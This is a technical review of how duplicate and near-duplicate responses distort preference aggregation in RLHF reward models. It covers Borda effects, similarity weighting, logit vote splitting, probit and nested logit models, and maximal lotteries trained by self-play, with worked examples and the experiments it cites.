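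With the standard loss, romance had the highest average reward in the first dataset and art had the highest in the second. With the weighted loss, each of the three topics had roughly the same average in both datasets, and romance had the highest in both.

The standard fit changes as Borda's rule predicts. If the simulated annotators always followed their instructions, romance would win 55% of its contests with other topics in the first dataset, and art would win 50%. In the second dataset, art would win 57% and romance 50%, because art does much better than romance against descriptions of food. The population has the same structure, including a majority cycle, as the one used to prove that the standard fit fails, so the experiment tests a case where clones should matter.

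Procaccia and colleagues argue that the datasets are too large for chance alone to explain the change, but the agreement with theory is better evidence than the size of the data. A lead of 55% to 50% is narrow for 1,000 comparisons. Even if the annotators followed their instructions perfectly, sampling noise would put art ahead in the first dataset about one time in ten.

The experiment shows that the clone effect can occur even when conditions differ from the theory in several ways. The copies were different texts on a similar theme, no response appeared in more than one comparison, and a neural network had to generalise from one text to another. The weights still helped. However, the experiment used a single prompt and invented annotators, so it cannot show how often real datasets contain harmful clones. Procaccia and colleagues acknowledge this and add that answers to a plain request to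 describe Paris might not divide so sharply by topic.

The main literature contains no later test on human annotators. Halpern and colleagues restate the theorem in their June 2026 survey but report none.

### What the weights depend on

The weighted fit can be understood as an estimate of what the standard fit would produce if the data covered the whole response space, with every point given the same comparisons as the nearest response on the list. The result then depends on how much of the space each kind of answer occupies instead of how many times developers sampled it, but both influences are arbitrary.

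In the running example, the winner can depend on where the responses sit. By the previous section's calculation, A stays ahead of C only while B has less than about 36% of the total weight. Suppose the three responses sit at three corners of the square. If B is at (1, 0), its weight is 25% and A wins. If B is at (0, 0), its weight is 37.5% and C wins. The annotators' preferences are the same in both cases, and neither list contains a clone.

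Halpern and colleagues point out that the guarantee holds only relative to a chosen embedding, distance and response space. Developers no longer need to find every duplicate, but they have to specify when two responses count as close. If the embedding mostly reflects style, for example, two formal answers that disagree may share weight while a formal and a casual version of the same answer do not.

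The response space is the hardest of these to choose. For the main Paris results, Procaccia and colleagues used a 1,500-dimensional cube with sides of length 1. OpenAI's embeddings have length 1, so no two responses can be more than 2 units apart, but a typical point in the cube is more than 11 units from any given response. Nearly all of the cube is therefore far from the embedding of any text, and small differences between long distances determine which response is nearest.

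Procaccia and colleagues acknowledge that many points in the cube may not correspond to reasonable answers. They repeated the analysis with a space containing only vectors close to the data, meaning that every coordinate of a vector is within a factor of two of the same coordinate in some observed response. Romance again led in both datasets. This is reassuring, but both tests used the same embedding and the same two sets of comparisons.

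Exact volumes are also impractical to calculate in so many dimensions. Procaccia and colleagues instead drew 100,000 random points and counted how many were nearest to each response. With about 2,000 responses, each gets 50 points on average, so the estimated weight of an average response is typically off by around 14%. A response with a very small region may get no points, and the fit then ignores it.

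The theorem also does not cover sparse data, which are common in practice because developers often generate two new responses for each comparison and never reuse them. The Paris experiment suggests that a neural network can partly make up for this by learning from similar texts, but there is no proof that it will.

### Merging and clustering

Merging copies before training is a simpler repair, and it works completely for exact duplicates. For near-copies, developers could group similar responses into clusters, give each cluster the same weight and divide that weight equally among its members. In the running example, each B gets half of its cluster's weight. This method does not require a response space.

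Clustering could also help with sparse data. Procaccia and colleagues suggest treating each cluster as a single alternative, since a cluster would take part in many comparisons even if each of its members took part in only one. Some clusters might still be near-copies of others, so Procaccia and colleagues would then apply the weights to the clusters. They leave open how the choice of clustering method would affect the result.

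That choice can decide the outcome. In the Paris example, romance wins under Borda's rule if the method puts food and restaurants in one cluster, and art wins if it separates them. Texts can also form a chain in which each is similar to the next but the first and last are very different. A clustering method has to break such a chain somewhere or treat all of it as one answer.

Region weights avoid these sudden breaks between clusters. They are harder to calculate and explain, though, and a developer who mainly wants to remove obvious paraphrases may find clustering good enough.

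### Sharing weight more evenly

The same problem arises when developers combine many tests of an AI model into one benchmark score. If several tests measure nearly the same skill, an ordinary average favours models that are good at it. *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (Berriaud and Wattenhofer, 2025) proposes weights for this case and criticises those of Procaccia and colleagues.

Their main objection is that near-copies can have very different weights. In the square, (1, 1) has a weight of 0.025 and its neighbour has 0.395. If the neighbour moves exactly onto (1, 1), the two tie everywhere and both weights suddenly change to 0.1875. In a benchmark, someone could remove almost all of a test's influence by adding a carefully placed near-copy.

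Berriaud and Wattenhofer instead draw a ball of radius $r$ around every test. For each point inside at least one ball, one vote is split equally among the tests whose balls contain that point. A test's weight is its share of all the votes. They prove that, with straight-line distance, every test gets some weight, near-copies get nearly equal weights, and small changes to the tests change the weights only slightly. Adding a near-copy has no appreciable effect on the weights of tests more than $2r$ away.

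But it can affect tests nearer than that. If two tests lie on a line at distance 1 and $r = 1$, each has half the weight. Adding an exact copy of the first gives the two copies 56% together and reduces the other test to 44%, because the copies take two thirds of the votes where the balls overlap. More copies would reduce the other test's share further, towards a third.

Some compromise like this is unavoidable. Berriaud and Wattenhofer show that no weighting rule can treat symmetrical items alike, keep the total weight of every group of near-copies stable, and always give near-copies nearly equal weights. Suppose two distant items have half the weight each, and one splits into two close neighbours with a quarter each. If one neighbour then splits into two much closer copies, each copy must get an eighth to keep their total weight stable. The other neighbour still has a quarter, although it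 is close to both copies.

Procaccia and colleagues keep the total weight of a group of near-copies stable but let the shares within it be unequal. This suits a reward model, because with representative data near-copies have almost the same comparison results, and it hardly matters which of them carries the weight. Unequal shares are a disadvantage when each response has only one noisy comparison, because a single result may then represent a whole group of answers. Ball weights would not provide the same guarantee, since copying one response can change the weight of a moderately similar one.

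The ball weights also take a lot of computation. Random sampling can estimate them, and the number of samples needed does not grow with the number of dimensions. But for 100 tests, the worst-case formula gives about 40 billion samples per test to guarantee an error of at most 0.001 in every weight with 95% confidence. A useful estimate may need far fewer.

In *Spectral Ratings*, Kaisers, Gemp and colleagues (2026) applied another kind of similarity weighting to the scores of 76 models on 14,042 questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects. They found 106 questions that appear twice. Using the angle between embeddings to measure similarity, they found that 740 questions in total, or about 5%, were exact or approximate copies.

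Their method gives more weight to questions whose embeddings point in directions that few other questions cover. The new ranking reversed only 21 of the 2,850 pairs of models in the ordinary ranking by average score. This does not establish that near-copies do little harm in this benchmark, because the method hardly penalises a single duplicate. With so many questions and only 768 embedding dimensions, two copies of a typical question still count for about 1.9 times as much as one. The method is better at limiting the influence of large clusters. Kaisers and colleagues showed this with artificial data by adding copies of one question to a set of 100. A narrow specialist overtook a generalist after about 100 copies in the ordinary average, compared with about 10,000 under the new weights.

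### Copies that are slightly worse

The philosopher William MacAskill proposed a similar repair for a different kind of vote. Someone who is unsure which moral theory is correct could treat the decision about what to do as a vote among the theories, weighting each by how likely it seems. For theories that only rank the options, MacAskill favours Borda's rule, but its result depends on how finely we divide the options. For example, giving to a charity by card and giving by cheque could count as one option or two.

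MacAskill's answer, which also appears in *Moral Uncertainty*, his 2020 book with Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord, is to use a measure that gives each option a size. Dividing an option divides its size among the parts. An option's score under a theory is the total size of the options ranked below it minus the total size of those ranked above it. Somebody has to choose this measure, just as somebody has to choose one for the response space.

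Suppose a person gives 60% probability to a theory that prefers A to B and 40% to one that prefers B to A. Each option has size ½, so A scores 0.1 and B scores −0.1. If B is then split into two versions, each of size ¼, and both theories are indifferent between them, the scores stay the same. But if both theories rank the second version just below the first, the first version scores 0.15 and beats A. So the measure reduces the teaming effect of an inferior copy but does not remove it.

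Region weights have the same limitation. In the running example, suppose developers add three slightly worse versions of B, all 100 annotators prefer the original to each of them, and the four versions share B's weight equally. If a response's comparison with itself counts as a tie, A still has 162 points and C still has 160. The original B gains 37.5 points, rising from 128 to 165.5, and takes first place even though the weights limit its gain to 50 points.

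The theorem's assumptions exclude this case, but it could easily arise in practice. A spelling mistake may barely move an answer in the embedding, yet most annotators would choose the correctly spelled version. Someone who wanted to promote an answer could therefore submit it along with several misspelled copies.

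## What goes wrong when annotators choose among more than two responses?

The reward models discussed so far learn from pairs of responses. Developers could instead show an annotator a longer list and ask only for the best response. But similar responses can then split the first choices, as Oregon's two Republicans may have split the vote in 1934, and the standard model treats the split as a lack of support.

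### The red bus and the blue bus

Luce's IIA, published in 1959, requires the ratio of two choice probabilities to be the same on every menu. The economist Gerard Debreu objected a year later. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) recount in *Similar Models, Broken Odds* that his example involved two recordings of one piece of music, and that later writers retold it with buses. Suppose half of a town's commuters drive and half take a red bus. The bus company then adds a blue bus that is identical except for its colour. The drivers should keep driving, and the two buses should share the other half of the commuters. But Luce's condition requires the car and the red bus to stay equally popular. Since nobody cares about the colour, the blue bus must be as popular as the red one, so the model gives each option a third and wrongly predicts that one driver in three will switch to the bus.

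The logit model, which the economist Daniel McFadden developed for predicting choices of this kind, has the same problem. It extends the Bradley–Terry model to longer menus. Each annotator's value for response $i$ is $U_i = r_i + \varepsilon_i$, where $r_i$ is a score common to everyone and $\varepsilon_i$ is personal taste. The model draws the taste term independently for each response from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve. The annotator picks the response with the highest value, which leads to

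$$P(i \mid S) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{\sum_{j \in S} e^{r_j}}$$

*Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) gives the standard derivation. If $\varepsilon_i$ has a Gumbel distribution, $e^{-\varepsilon_i}$ behaves like the waiting time for a random event such as a radioactive decay. So $e^{-U_i}$ behaves like the waiting time for an event that occurs at rate $e^{r_i}$, and the response with the highest $U_i$ has the shortest wait. When several such events are independent, the probability that each happens first is its share of the total rate, which is the formula above.

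In the logit model, the ratio of the probability of choosing $i$ to that of choosing $j$ is $e^{r_i - r_j}$, whatever the other options are, so the model satisfies Luce's IIA. Luce also proved that any rule satisfying this condition must have the logit form, with scores that each depend on one option alone. *Prism-1* (2026) uses this theorem to design a classifier.

The problem arises because the logit model draws its taste terms independently. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF and IIA*, imagine three messages that guess someone's favourite pet: "dog", "cat" and "feline". Someone who values "cat" highly should value "feline" just as highly, because the words mean the same thing. The logit model draws a separate taste for each word, which gives cats two chances to rank first. If people are evenly divided between "dog" and "cat", the model predicts that adding "feline" reduces the share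 for "dog" from a half to a third. Realistically, "dog" would keep its half and the two words for cats would get a quarter each.

### How a majority's favourite gets the lower score

Real annotators would split their choices among similar responses, but the reward model is fitted with a logit formula that doesn't allow for splitting. Suppose each query contains one concise answer and three interchangeable detailed ones. If 70% of annotators prefer detail and choose among the three at random, each detailed answer gets 23.3% of the choices and the concise one gets 30%. The logit fit therefore gives the concise answer the highest score and predicts that it would win 56% of head-to-head comparisons with a detailed answer, when it would actually win 30%.

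| Annotators who prefer detail | Choices for each detailed answer | Choices for the concise answer | Fitted chance that a detailed answer wins a pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | 40% | 33% |
| 70% | 23.3% | 30% | 44% |
| 75% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 90% | 30% | 10% | 75% |

The order is correct only when more than 75% prefer detail, and even then the fit understates the size of that majority. With $k$ interchangeable answers, the fit divides the true odds by $k$. More data of the same kind would only make developers more confident in the wrong scores.

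Xu and colleagues suggest that converting each choice into several pairwise comparisons might be more robust. Whether it is depends on what annotators report. Suppose they report only their favourite, and developers record that it beat each of the other three answers. For every 100 annotators, the concise answer then gets 30 × 3 = 90 wins over detailed answers and only 70 losses, so it again appears to win 56% of the time. If annotators instead rank all four answers, the 70 who prefer detail put all three detailed answers above the concise one. The detailed answers then win 210 comparisons and lose 90, which gives the correct 70%.

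### The Oppenheimer experiment

Xu and colleagues tested this with answers to the question "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" They sampled 200 answers from each of two models, GPT-3.5, which tended to be concise, and GPT-4, which tended to be more informative, and kept half for testing. They built two training sets of 800 queries each. Each query in the first set had one answer from each model, while each query in the second had one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers.

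GPT-4 also played the annotators. For each query, the experimenters asked it to choose either as someone who wanted a concise answer, with probability 30%, or as someone who wanted to learn more, with probability 70%. It picked a GPT-4 answer about 70% of the time, whether the query had two answers or four. Luce's IIA would not allow this. For example, an annotator who picks the concise answer from a pair 40% of the time should pick it from the longer list only 2/11 of the time, or about 18%. (The paper says two thirds here, which is a slip.)

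The reward model was a small version of Google's PaLM 2 language model, trained with the standard loss. When trained on pairs, it agreed with the simulated annotators on about 70% of 1,000 new pairs, about as well as it could do by always preferring GPT-4's answers. When trained on queries with four answers, it tended to score GPT-3.5's answers higher than GPT-4's, and its accuracy fell below 50%.

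The result matches the arithmetic, since 70% is below the 75% limit, but a slightly larger majority might have hidden the reversal. Xu and colleagues report results for only one prompt, though they say others gave similar results. They also chose the mixture of three answers to one. The experiment shows that the failure can still occur in a real neural network trained on varied wordings, but not how often ordinary data would cause it.

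### When the starting model chooses the menu

In practice the language model being trained often supplies the responses, so the number of near-copies on each list varies. Xu and colleagues analyse a population with two types of people, each of whom likes one category of message and is indifferent between messages within it. Let $s$ be the probability that the starting model produces a message from the more popular category, and let $n$ be the number of responses in each query. The reward model favours the wrong category if the share of people who prefer the popular one is below

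$$F(s) = \frac{s - s^n}{1 - s^n - (1-s)^n}$$

This is the average share of the popular category in queries that contain both categories. The reward model therefore goes wrong when people choose the popular category less often than they would by picking a response at random. If 60% of people prefer a category that the starting model produces 80% of the time, the limit for queries with four responses is about 66%, so the reward model reverses the majority's preference. This failure is more likely when the starting model produces more of what people want.

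With two responses, $F(s)$ is always one half. A mixed query contains exactly one response of each kind, so votes can't split, and the majority's category gets the higher score. The usual pairwise pipeline therefore largely avoids vote splitting. It still has the weaknesses described in the earlier sections, where copies change how much each pairwise comparison counts.

Xu and colleagues prove that, with three or more responses and a popular share below the limit, the trained model's probability of producing the popular category falls to zero as the dataset grows. It reaches zero partly because their penalty for drifting from the starting model loses its influence as data accumulate. With a fixed penalty, training would still push the model in the wrong direction, but the probability might not reach zero. They prove the same result for the version of DPO that accepts choice sets of any size.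 Such sets arise when a language model suggests several replies to a customer service agent, who sends one of them.

Two other training methods fail even when annotators compare only two responses at a time. One is inclusive learning, which is meant to make a model reflect the variety of people's preferences. If 60% of people prefer one idea, the model should express it about 60% of the time. The method scores each message by its log-probability. If people prefer messages about idea X to messages about idea Y by 60 to 40, the trained model makes each X message 1.5 times as probable as each Y message. X then gets the intended 60% of the total probability if each idea can be expressed in ten ways, but only 15/115, or about 13%, if there are ten ways to express X and 100 to express Y.

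Xu and colleagues prove that, under inclusive learning and sequence likelihood calibration, the probability of X tends to zero as the number of ways to express Y grows. Sequence likelihood calibration trains a model to make the preferred message more probable than the rejected one by a set margin. They expect both methods to favour longer answers, because a long answer can usually be worded in more ways. DPO avoids this particular problem when it learns from pairs, because it scores a message by how much its probability has changed from the starting model, so the number of wordings largely cancels out.

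### Models that allow for near-copies

The nested logit puts similar options into groups called nests. A parameter $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 describes how different the options in a nest are. For "dog" against $n$ equally attractive words for cats, the model predicts

$$P(\text{dog}) = \frac{1}{1 + n^{\lambda}}$$

When $\lambda$ is 1, the model is the ordinary logit, and "dog" gets a one-third share against "cat" and "feline". As $\lambda$ approaches 0, the share for "dog" returns to a half. In the example with 70% support for detailed answers, putting the three detailed answers in one nest gives them the higher score for any $\lambda$ below about 0.77.

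However, someone has to choose the nests, just as with the clusters or distances in the previous section's repairs. The right grouping can be unclear, because an answer may share its conclusion with one response and its tone with another.

The correlated probit avoids fixed groups. It gives the taste terms a joint normal distribution, so a person who likes one response can be more likely to like another. If the terms for $i$ and $j$ have standard deviation $\sigma$ and correlation $\rho$, then

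$$P(i \succ j) = \Phi\left(\frac{r_i - r_j}{\sigma\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. When the correlation is high, people who compare the two responses mostly agree on which is better, so even a small difference in scores produces a lopsided result.

But a lopsided result could also mean a large difference in scores, and a single pair isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) proves that even all the pairs together aren't enough, because for any correlated probit with three or more options, infinitely many others predict exactly the same pairwise choices. For example, if all the scores are equal, every pair splits 50 to 50 whatever the correlations are.

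A third approach is to assume several types of people, each with their own logit scores. This can represent the pet lovers directly, but it may need even longer menus. *Learning Mixed Multinomial Logit Model from Ordinal Data* (2014) gives two different mixtures of two types over four options that cannot be distinguished using choices among two or three options. Zhao and Xia (2019), in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders*, prove that choices from menus of up to four options are enough to identify a mixture of two types.

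### What a choice among three reveals

Cherapanamjeri and colleagues show that asking people for the best of three responses solves the probit's identification problem. If "dog", "cat" and "feline" all tie in pairwise comparisons, each gets a third of the choices among all three when tastes for them are independent, but "dog" gets close to half when "cat" and "feline" appeal to the same people. The way choices split can mislead an ordinary reward model, but it is also evidence of which responses appeal to the same people.

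Their theorem shows that, for any number of responses, the pairwise results and the choices from every set of three determine all the scores and correlations, except for changes to the overall scale that don't affect any choice. So pairwise queries protect the standard model from vote-splitting by hiding some of the structure of a mixed population. Choices among three or more responses reveal that structure, but developers need a model that can use it.

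They also need much more data. Estimating all the correlations requires every pair of responses to appear together in many queries, and 1,000 responses make almost half a million pairs. This is a serious obstacle for RLHF, because developers seldom reuse a response. A practical method would have to predict correlations from the text of the responses.

In one simulation, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues gave all options equal average scores but made tastes strongly correlated. They then used a person's ranking of four options to predict which of two others that person would prefer. The probit trained on best-of-three choices was right 79% of the time, while the logit did no better than chance. On real preferences for jokes, films and sushi, the gains were at most about two percentage points, because differences in overall popularity explained most choices. They did not test chatbot responses.

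The correlations can matter more when a developer or restaurant has to choose several options. For a menu of two kinds of sushi, the logit model gave fatty tuna and ordinary tuna, which had the highest average appeal. The probit model gave ordinary tuna and sea urchin, a kind that divides people and tends to appeal to those who don't like tuna.

### Do real choosers split their votes?

The pet example assumes perfect synonyms. Bakshi and colleagues tested how strong the effect is when two answers come from closely related "sibling" models, such as Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.3. Eight language models answered 200 prompts, and four other models judged the answers in menus of two or three. The researchers measured the odds of choosing an answer from a model outside the pair over the first sibling's answer. They compared these odds when the third answer came from the second sibling and when it came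 from an unrelated model of similar strength.

Under Luce's IIA, the odds would not change, while perfect copies that split their votes evenly would double them. Adding the second sibling raised the odds by about 10% on average, with a 95% interval from about 5% to 17%. But this average pools choices over all prompts, so the increase may just reflect siblings doing well on the same prompts. Within individual prompts, the increase was only about 3% and the interval included zero, although two of the four judges showed a clear effect. The within-prompt result is more relevant to reward models, which score answers to a given prompt.

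Bakshi and colleagues also examined PRISM, a dataset in which 1,396 people saw up to four answers to their own prompts and rated each one. People's ratings of answers from related models tended to rise and fall together, as a correlated probit would predict. But the shift in choices was clear for only one pair, Claude 2.0 and Claude 2.1, where the presence of the related model raised the unrelated model's odds by about 49% (interval 8% to 99%). The human evidence is therefore consistent with the expected effect but limited.

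A paraphrase is closer to a true clone. In *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) added a paraphrase of a wrong answer to the options given to a commercial text classifier, mostly on questions about what a customer or user wanted. They used cases where the classifier gave substantial probability to both the right answer and the wrong one. The right answer's probability fell only from 66% to 64%, whereas under Luce's IIA it would have fallen to about 49%. But the paraphrase got only about a third of the two wrong answers' combined probability, so the classifier did not treat them as fully interchangeable.

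Even an unrelated option with almost no chance of being chosen changed the odds between the other two. Scoring each option with a separate yes-or-no question removed nearly all of this dependence but reduced accuracy by 8.7 percentage points. *Rigel-Ladon* (2026) repeated the added-option test on an open model and also found violations of Luce's IIA. These tests used classification tasks, which have one correct answer, so the results may not predict how people choose between two good answers.

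An added option can also act as a decoy, meaning that it is clearly worse than one of the original options but not the other. In the attraction effect, a decoy makes people favour the option that clearly beats it. *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (2026) traces this effect to a 1982 study by Joel Huber and colleagues. If the decoy raises that option's share of choices, the nested logit, the probit and mixtures of types all fail to explain it. In those models, each person picks whatever they value most, so a new option can reduce the other options' shares but never raise them.

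Rajput and colleagues found no attraction effect. Options similar to the wrong answer took probability from it. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) asked twelve models to choose between investments with different risks and returns. Adding a clearly inferior third investment could change how strongly a model preferred one of the original two, but the model's ranking of those two was relatively stable.

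### Mixed preferences inside one model

Developers increasingly use language models as annotators, and a single model's choices can resemble those of a mixed population. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) asked seven open-weight models to compare jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes, repeating each comparison with different wordings and with the options in both orders.

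Strong stochastic transitivity requires that if a chooser picks X over Y at least half the time and Y over Z at least half the time, it picks X over Z at least as often as in the more lopsided of those two comparisons. Any choice model with one score per option and independent, identically distributed noise must satisfy this. In nearly every test, the language models tested violated it more than such noise could explain. For example, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

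A mixture of several rankings usually predicted new comparisons at least as well as a single ranking, with the largest gains on the moral dilemmas and half-lives. On the factual questions, the different rankings seemed to reflect persistent mistakes about particular items, so they don't necessarily represent different values. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that correlated noise could produce similar patterns.

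Every menu in their test had two options, so the test does not show what happens when a third is added. Choices that violate strong stochastic transitivity rule out the logit model, but choices that satisfy it can still violate Luce's IIA. In the pet example, every pair splits 50 to 50, which satisfies strong stochastic transitivity, yet adding "feline" to the menu changes the ratio of "dog" to "cat" from one to two.

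## Do randomised rules handle clones better?

A reward model gives each response one score, and most voting rules pick one winner, so both have to break a majority cycle somewhere. A randomised rule can instead return a lottery, which gives each alternative a probability. This suits language models because they already produce answers by sampling. One such rule, maximal lotteries, needs only the majority margins and fully protects against exact clones.

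### Solving a cycle by hand

Imagine a game in which two players each choose a lottery over the alternatives. They draw one alternative from each lottery, and the first player wins the majority margin of the first alternative over the second (or pays it, if the margin is negative). A maximal lottery is an optimal strategy in this game. If $M(x,y)$ is the margin of $x$ over $y$, the lottery $p$ is maximal when

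$$\sum_x p(x)\,M(x,y) \ge 0 \quad \text{for every alternative } y$$

A maximal lottery is one that no alternative, and therefore no other lottery, beats on average. John von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that one exists. When there is a Condorcet winner, the only maximal lottery gives it probability 1.

In the twelve-voter cycle of the first section, P beats Q by 4 votes, Q beats R by 6 and R beats P by 2. Suppose the lottery gives all three some probability. Its average margin against itself must be zero, so its margin against each of the three must be exactly zero:

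$$2p_R - 4p_Q = 0, \qquad 4p_P - 6p_R = 0, \qquad 6p_Q - 2p_P = 0$$

The solution assigns probability 1/2 to P, 1/6 to Q and 1/3 to R. In a three-way cycle, each alternative's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. P gets the highest probability because Q beats R by the widest margin.

Now suppose P gains one or more clones.

| How voters compare the clones | Shares of the clones | Q | R |
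|---|---|---|---|
| Only P runs | P 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| Nine of the twelve prefer P2 to P | P2 1/2, P 0 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| Six prefer each | Any split that adds up to 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| P beats P2 by 4, P2 beats P3 by 6, P3 beats P by 2 | P 1/4, P2 1/12, P3 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/3 |

The clones' total probability never changes, and they divide it as they would in an election of their own. This is because dividing P's half of the old lottery according to a maximal lottery among the clones gives a new lottery that is also maximal. The new lottery does as well against Q or R as the old one did, since all the clones have the same margins against outsiders. Against a clone, the part of the lottery on Q and R does as well as it did against P, and the part on the clones has an expected margin of at least zero.

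In the running example with 100 annotators, A beats B by 52 to 48 and C by 60 to 40, so A has probability 1. If we add a copy of B, it also loses to A by 52 to 48 and A keeps probability 1, whereas the reward model moved C into first place. A also keeps probability 1 if we add slightly worse versions of B, which the similarity weights failed to correct for, because A beats each of them, however many there are.

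### The only rule with two kinds of consistency

*Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (Brandl, Brandt and Seedig, 2015) proves that maximal lotteries are the only randomised rule that satisfies both population consistency and composition consistency. Population consistency means that if the rule allows the same lottery for two separate groups of voters, it also allows that lottery for the two groups combined. Composition consistency, which an earlier section defined for ordinary voting rules, here means that a clone set's total probability does not depend on how many clones it contains or how voters rank them against each other, and that the rule divides this probability among the clones in the same proportions as if they were the only candidates.

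Random dictatorship, which draws a voter at random and elects that voter's favourite, shows what composition consistency adds. In the twelve-voter cycle, it gives P 5/12, Q 4/12 and R 3/12. After P gains a clone, P gets 3/12 and P2 gets 2/12, still 5/12 in total. But nine of the twelve voters prefer P2 to P, so random dictatorship between those two alone would elect P2 with probability 3/4. Adding the clone doesn't change the other candidates' chances, but the rule divides the clones' share by first places alone, ignoring how the seven voters who rank Q or R first compare P with P2.

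Population consistency holds because margins add when two groups of voters are combined. If a lottery has no negative average margin in either group, it has none in the combined electorate. Replacing each margin with its cube breaks population consistency but preserves composition consistency. Cubing would also raise P's share of the cycle from 50% to 75%, so composition consistency alone allows very different probabilities.

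Ordinary voting rules cannot satisfy both conditions. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (Brandl and Brandt, 2026) shows that population consistency conflicts even with plain independence of clones if the rule returns a set of tied winners and one extra voter can always break the tie. The paper also extends the uniqueness result from shares of an electorate to elections with a finite number of voters. The theorem assumes an unlimited supply of potential alternatives. With a finite supply, other rules can satisfy both conditions, but the lotteries they return must still be approximately maximal. There is only one maximal lottery when the number of voters is odd.

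### Training a language model to play the game

A computer can find a maximal lottery over a short list of responses exactly by using linear programming, as Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023) explain in *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*. But nobody can list every possible answer to a prompt, so a language model has to learn the lottery through training.

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, replace the reward model with a preference model, which reads two responses and estimates the chance that an annotator prefers the first. They then train the language model towards a policy $\pi$ (its distribution over responses) that does as well as possible against its strongest opponent:

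$$\max_\pi \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

Here $P(\pi \succ \pi')$ is the chance that a random annotator prefers a response from $\pi$ to one from $\pi'$. The solution is the maximal lottery when the list of responses to one prompt is fixed and there is no penalty for moving away from the starting model.

Self-play methods search for it by making the model compete with itself. In Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPO), the model generates several responses to a prompt, and the preference model compares them. Each response's reward is its average chance of beating the others, and a standard reinforcement learning step makes responses with higher rewards more likely. The process repeats with the updated model.

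That reward is a Borda score, but the opponents now come from the current model instead of a fixed dataset. Suppose training starts with A, C and two Bs, all equally likely. The Bs make up half the opponents, which is above the 36% limit from the section on reward models, so C scores higher than A at first. But B loses to both A and C, so the model produces it less often. Once B falls below 36%, A scores higher than C and can overtake it in probability.

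Munos and colleagues' main algorithm, Nash-MD, trains the model against a blend of its current version and the version it started from. They tested it on summarising text.

### What the starting model brings back

In practice, developers add a penalty for drifting from the starting model, as in RLHF. In the version that Halpern and colleagues describe, both players pay a penalty of $\tau$ times their Kullback–Leibler divergence from $\pi_{\text{base}}$. The game then has exactly one equilibrium, which *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) identifies as a quantal response equilibrium, a solution in which players favour better options without always choosing the best. It satisfies

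$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y)\, e^{P(y \succ \pi^*)/\tau}$$

The formula resembles the one for RLHF, with the reward replaced by the chance of beating the trained model itself.

Two copies that annotators like equally have the same chance of winning, so, as in RLHF, only their combined starting probability affects the other answers. The clone property therefore holds only if the starting model gives the copies together the same probability as the single answer they replace. The table gives the equation's solution for the running example.

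| Starting shares of A, B and C | $\tau$ | Final share of A | Final share of B | Final share of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33%, 33%, 33% | 0.05 | 66% | 14% | 20% |
| 25%, 50%, 25% | 0.05 | 56% | 20% | 24% |
| 1%, 98%, 1% | 0.05 | 5% | 67% | 28% |
| 1%, 98%, 1% | 0.01 | 58% | 30% | 12% |

In the third row, C ends up ahead of A, as it did in the reward model. The language model still produces B so often that doing well against B matters more than the direct contest between A and C. When A and C start with equal shares, A finishes ahead exactly when B's final share is below 36%. A weaker penalty solves the problem here, but developers use the penalty for other reasons, such as keeping the text fluent.

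The penalty also breaks composition consistency. If annotators prefer one wording of B to another, the two wordings together get less probability than a single wording with the same total starting probability would, because some of that starting probability is on the wording they like less.

Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, study a procedure for finding the regularised solution. They show that its first step gives the RLHF solution, with each response's reward equal to its average result against the starting model. If the procedure were stopped very early, the model would therefore depend on copies in much the same way as a reward model does.

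### The colour experiments

Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, compared RLHF with self-play by asking a model for its favourite colour. They generated preferences from three small populations:

| Population | Rankings, best first | RLHF's answer | Self-play's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two colours | 2 people: red, blue; 3 people: blue, red | Blue | Blue |
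| Green added | 2 people: red, green, blue; 3 people: blue, red, green | Red | Blue |
| Cycle | 1 person each: red, green, blue; green, blue, red; blue, red, green | One colour (green in this run) | About a third each |

Each dataset had 2,048 comparisons. For each comparison, the researchers drew two colours and a person at random and recorded which colour that person preferred. All the models were copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model that had not been trained to follow instructions. The researchers trained one copy as the reward model, a second using the reward model's scores, and a third using SPO.

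RLHF's switch from blue to red follows from the Borda scores. With only blue and red, blue wins by 3 to 2. With green added, red has 7 points, blue 6 and green 2. Blue is still the first choice of three of the five people, and self-play gave it a probability close to 1 in both cases.

These experiments demonstrate the theory cleanly, but their task is easier than real training. The self-play model looked up the share of people who preferred each colour in the dataset instead of learning a preference model. Both methods ran with no penalty for drifting from the starting model, so the experiments don't test the regularised version. A tenth of each self-play batch was colours drawn uniformly at random, so the model kept seeing every option. Open-ended answers can't be sampled this way because there is no full list of them to draw from.

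### Which independence do maximal lotteries satisfy?

In the second experiment by Maura-Rivero and colleagues, all five people rank green directly below red, so green is a clone of red. RLHF's mistake is the teaming effect from Borda elections. Self-play's success shows independence of clones, though the paper presents the experiment as evidence that maximal lotteries satisfy IIA.

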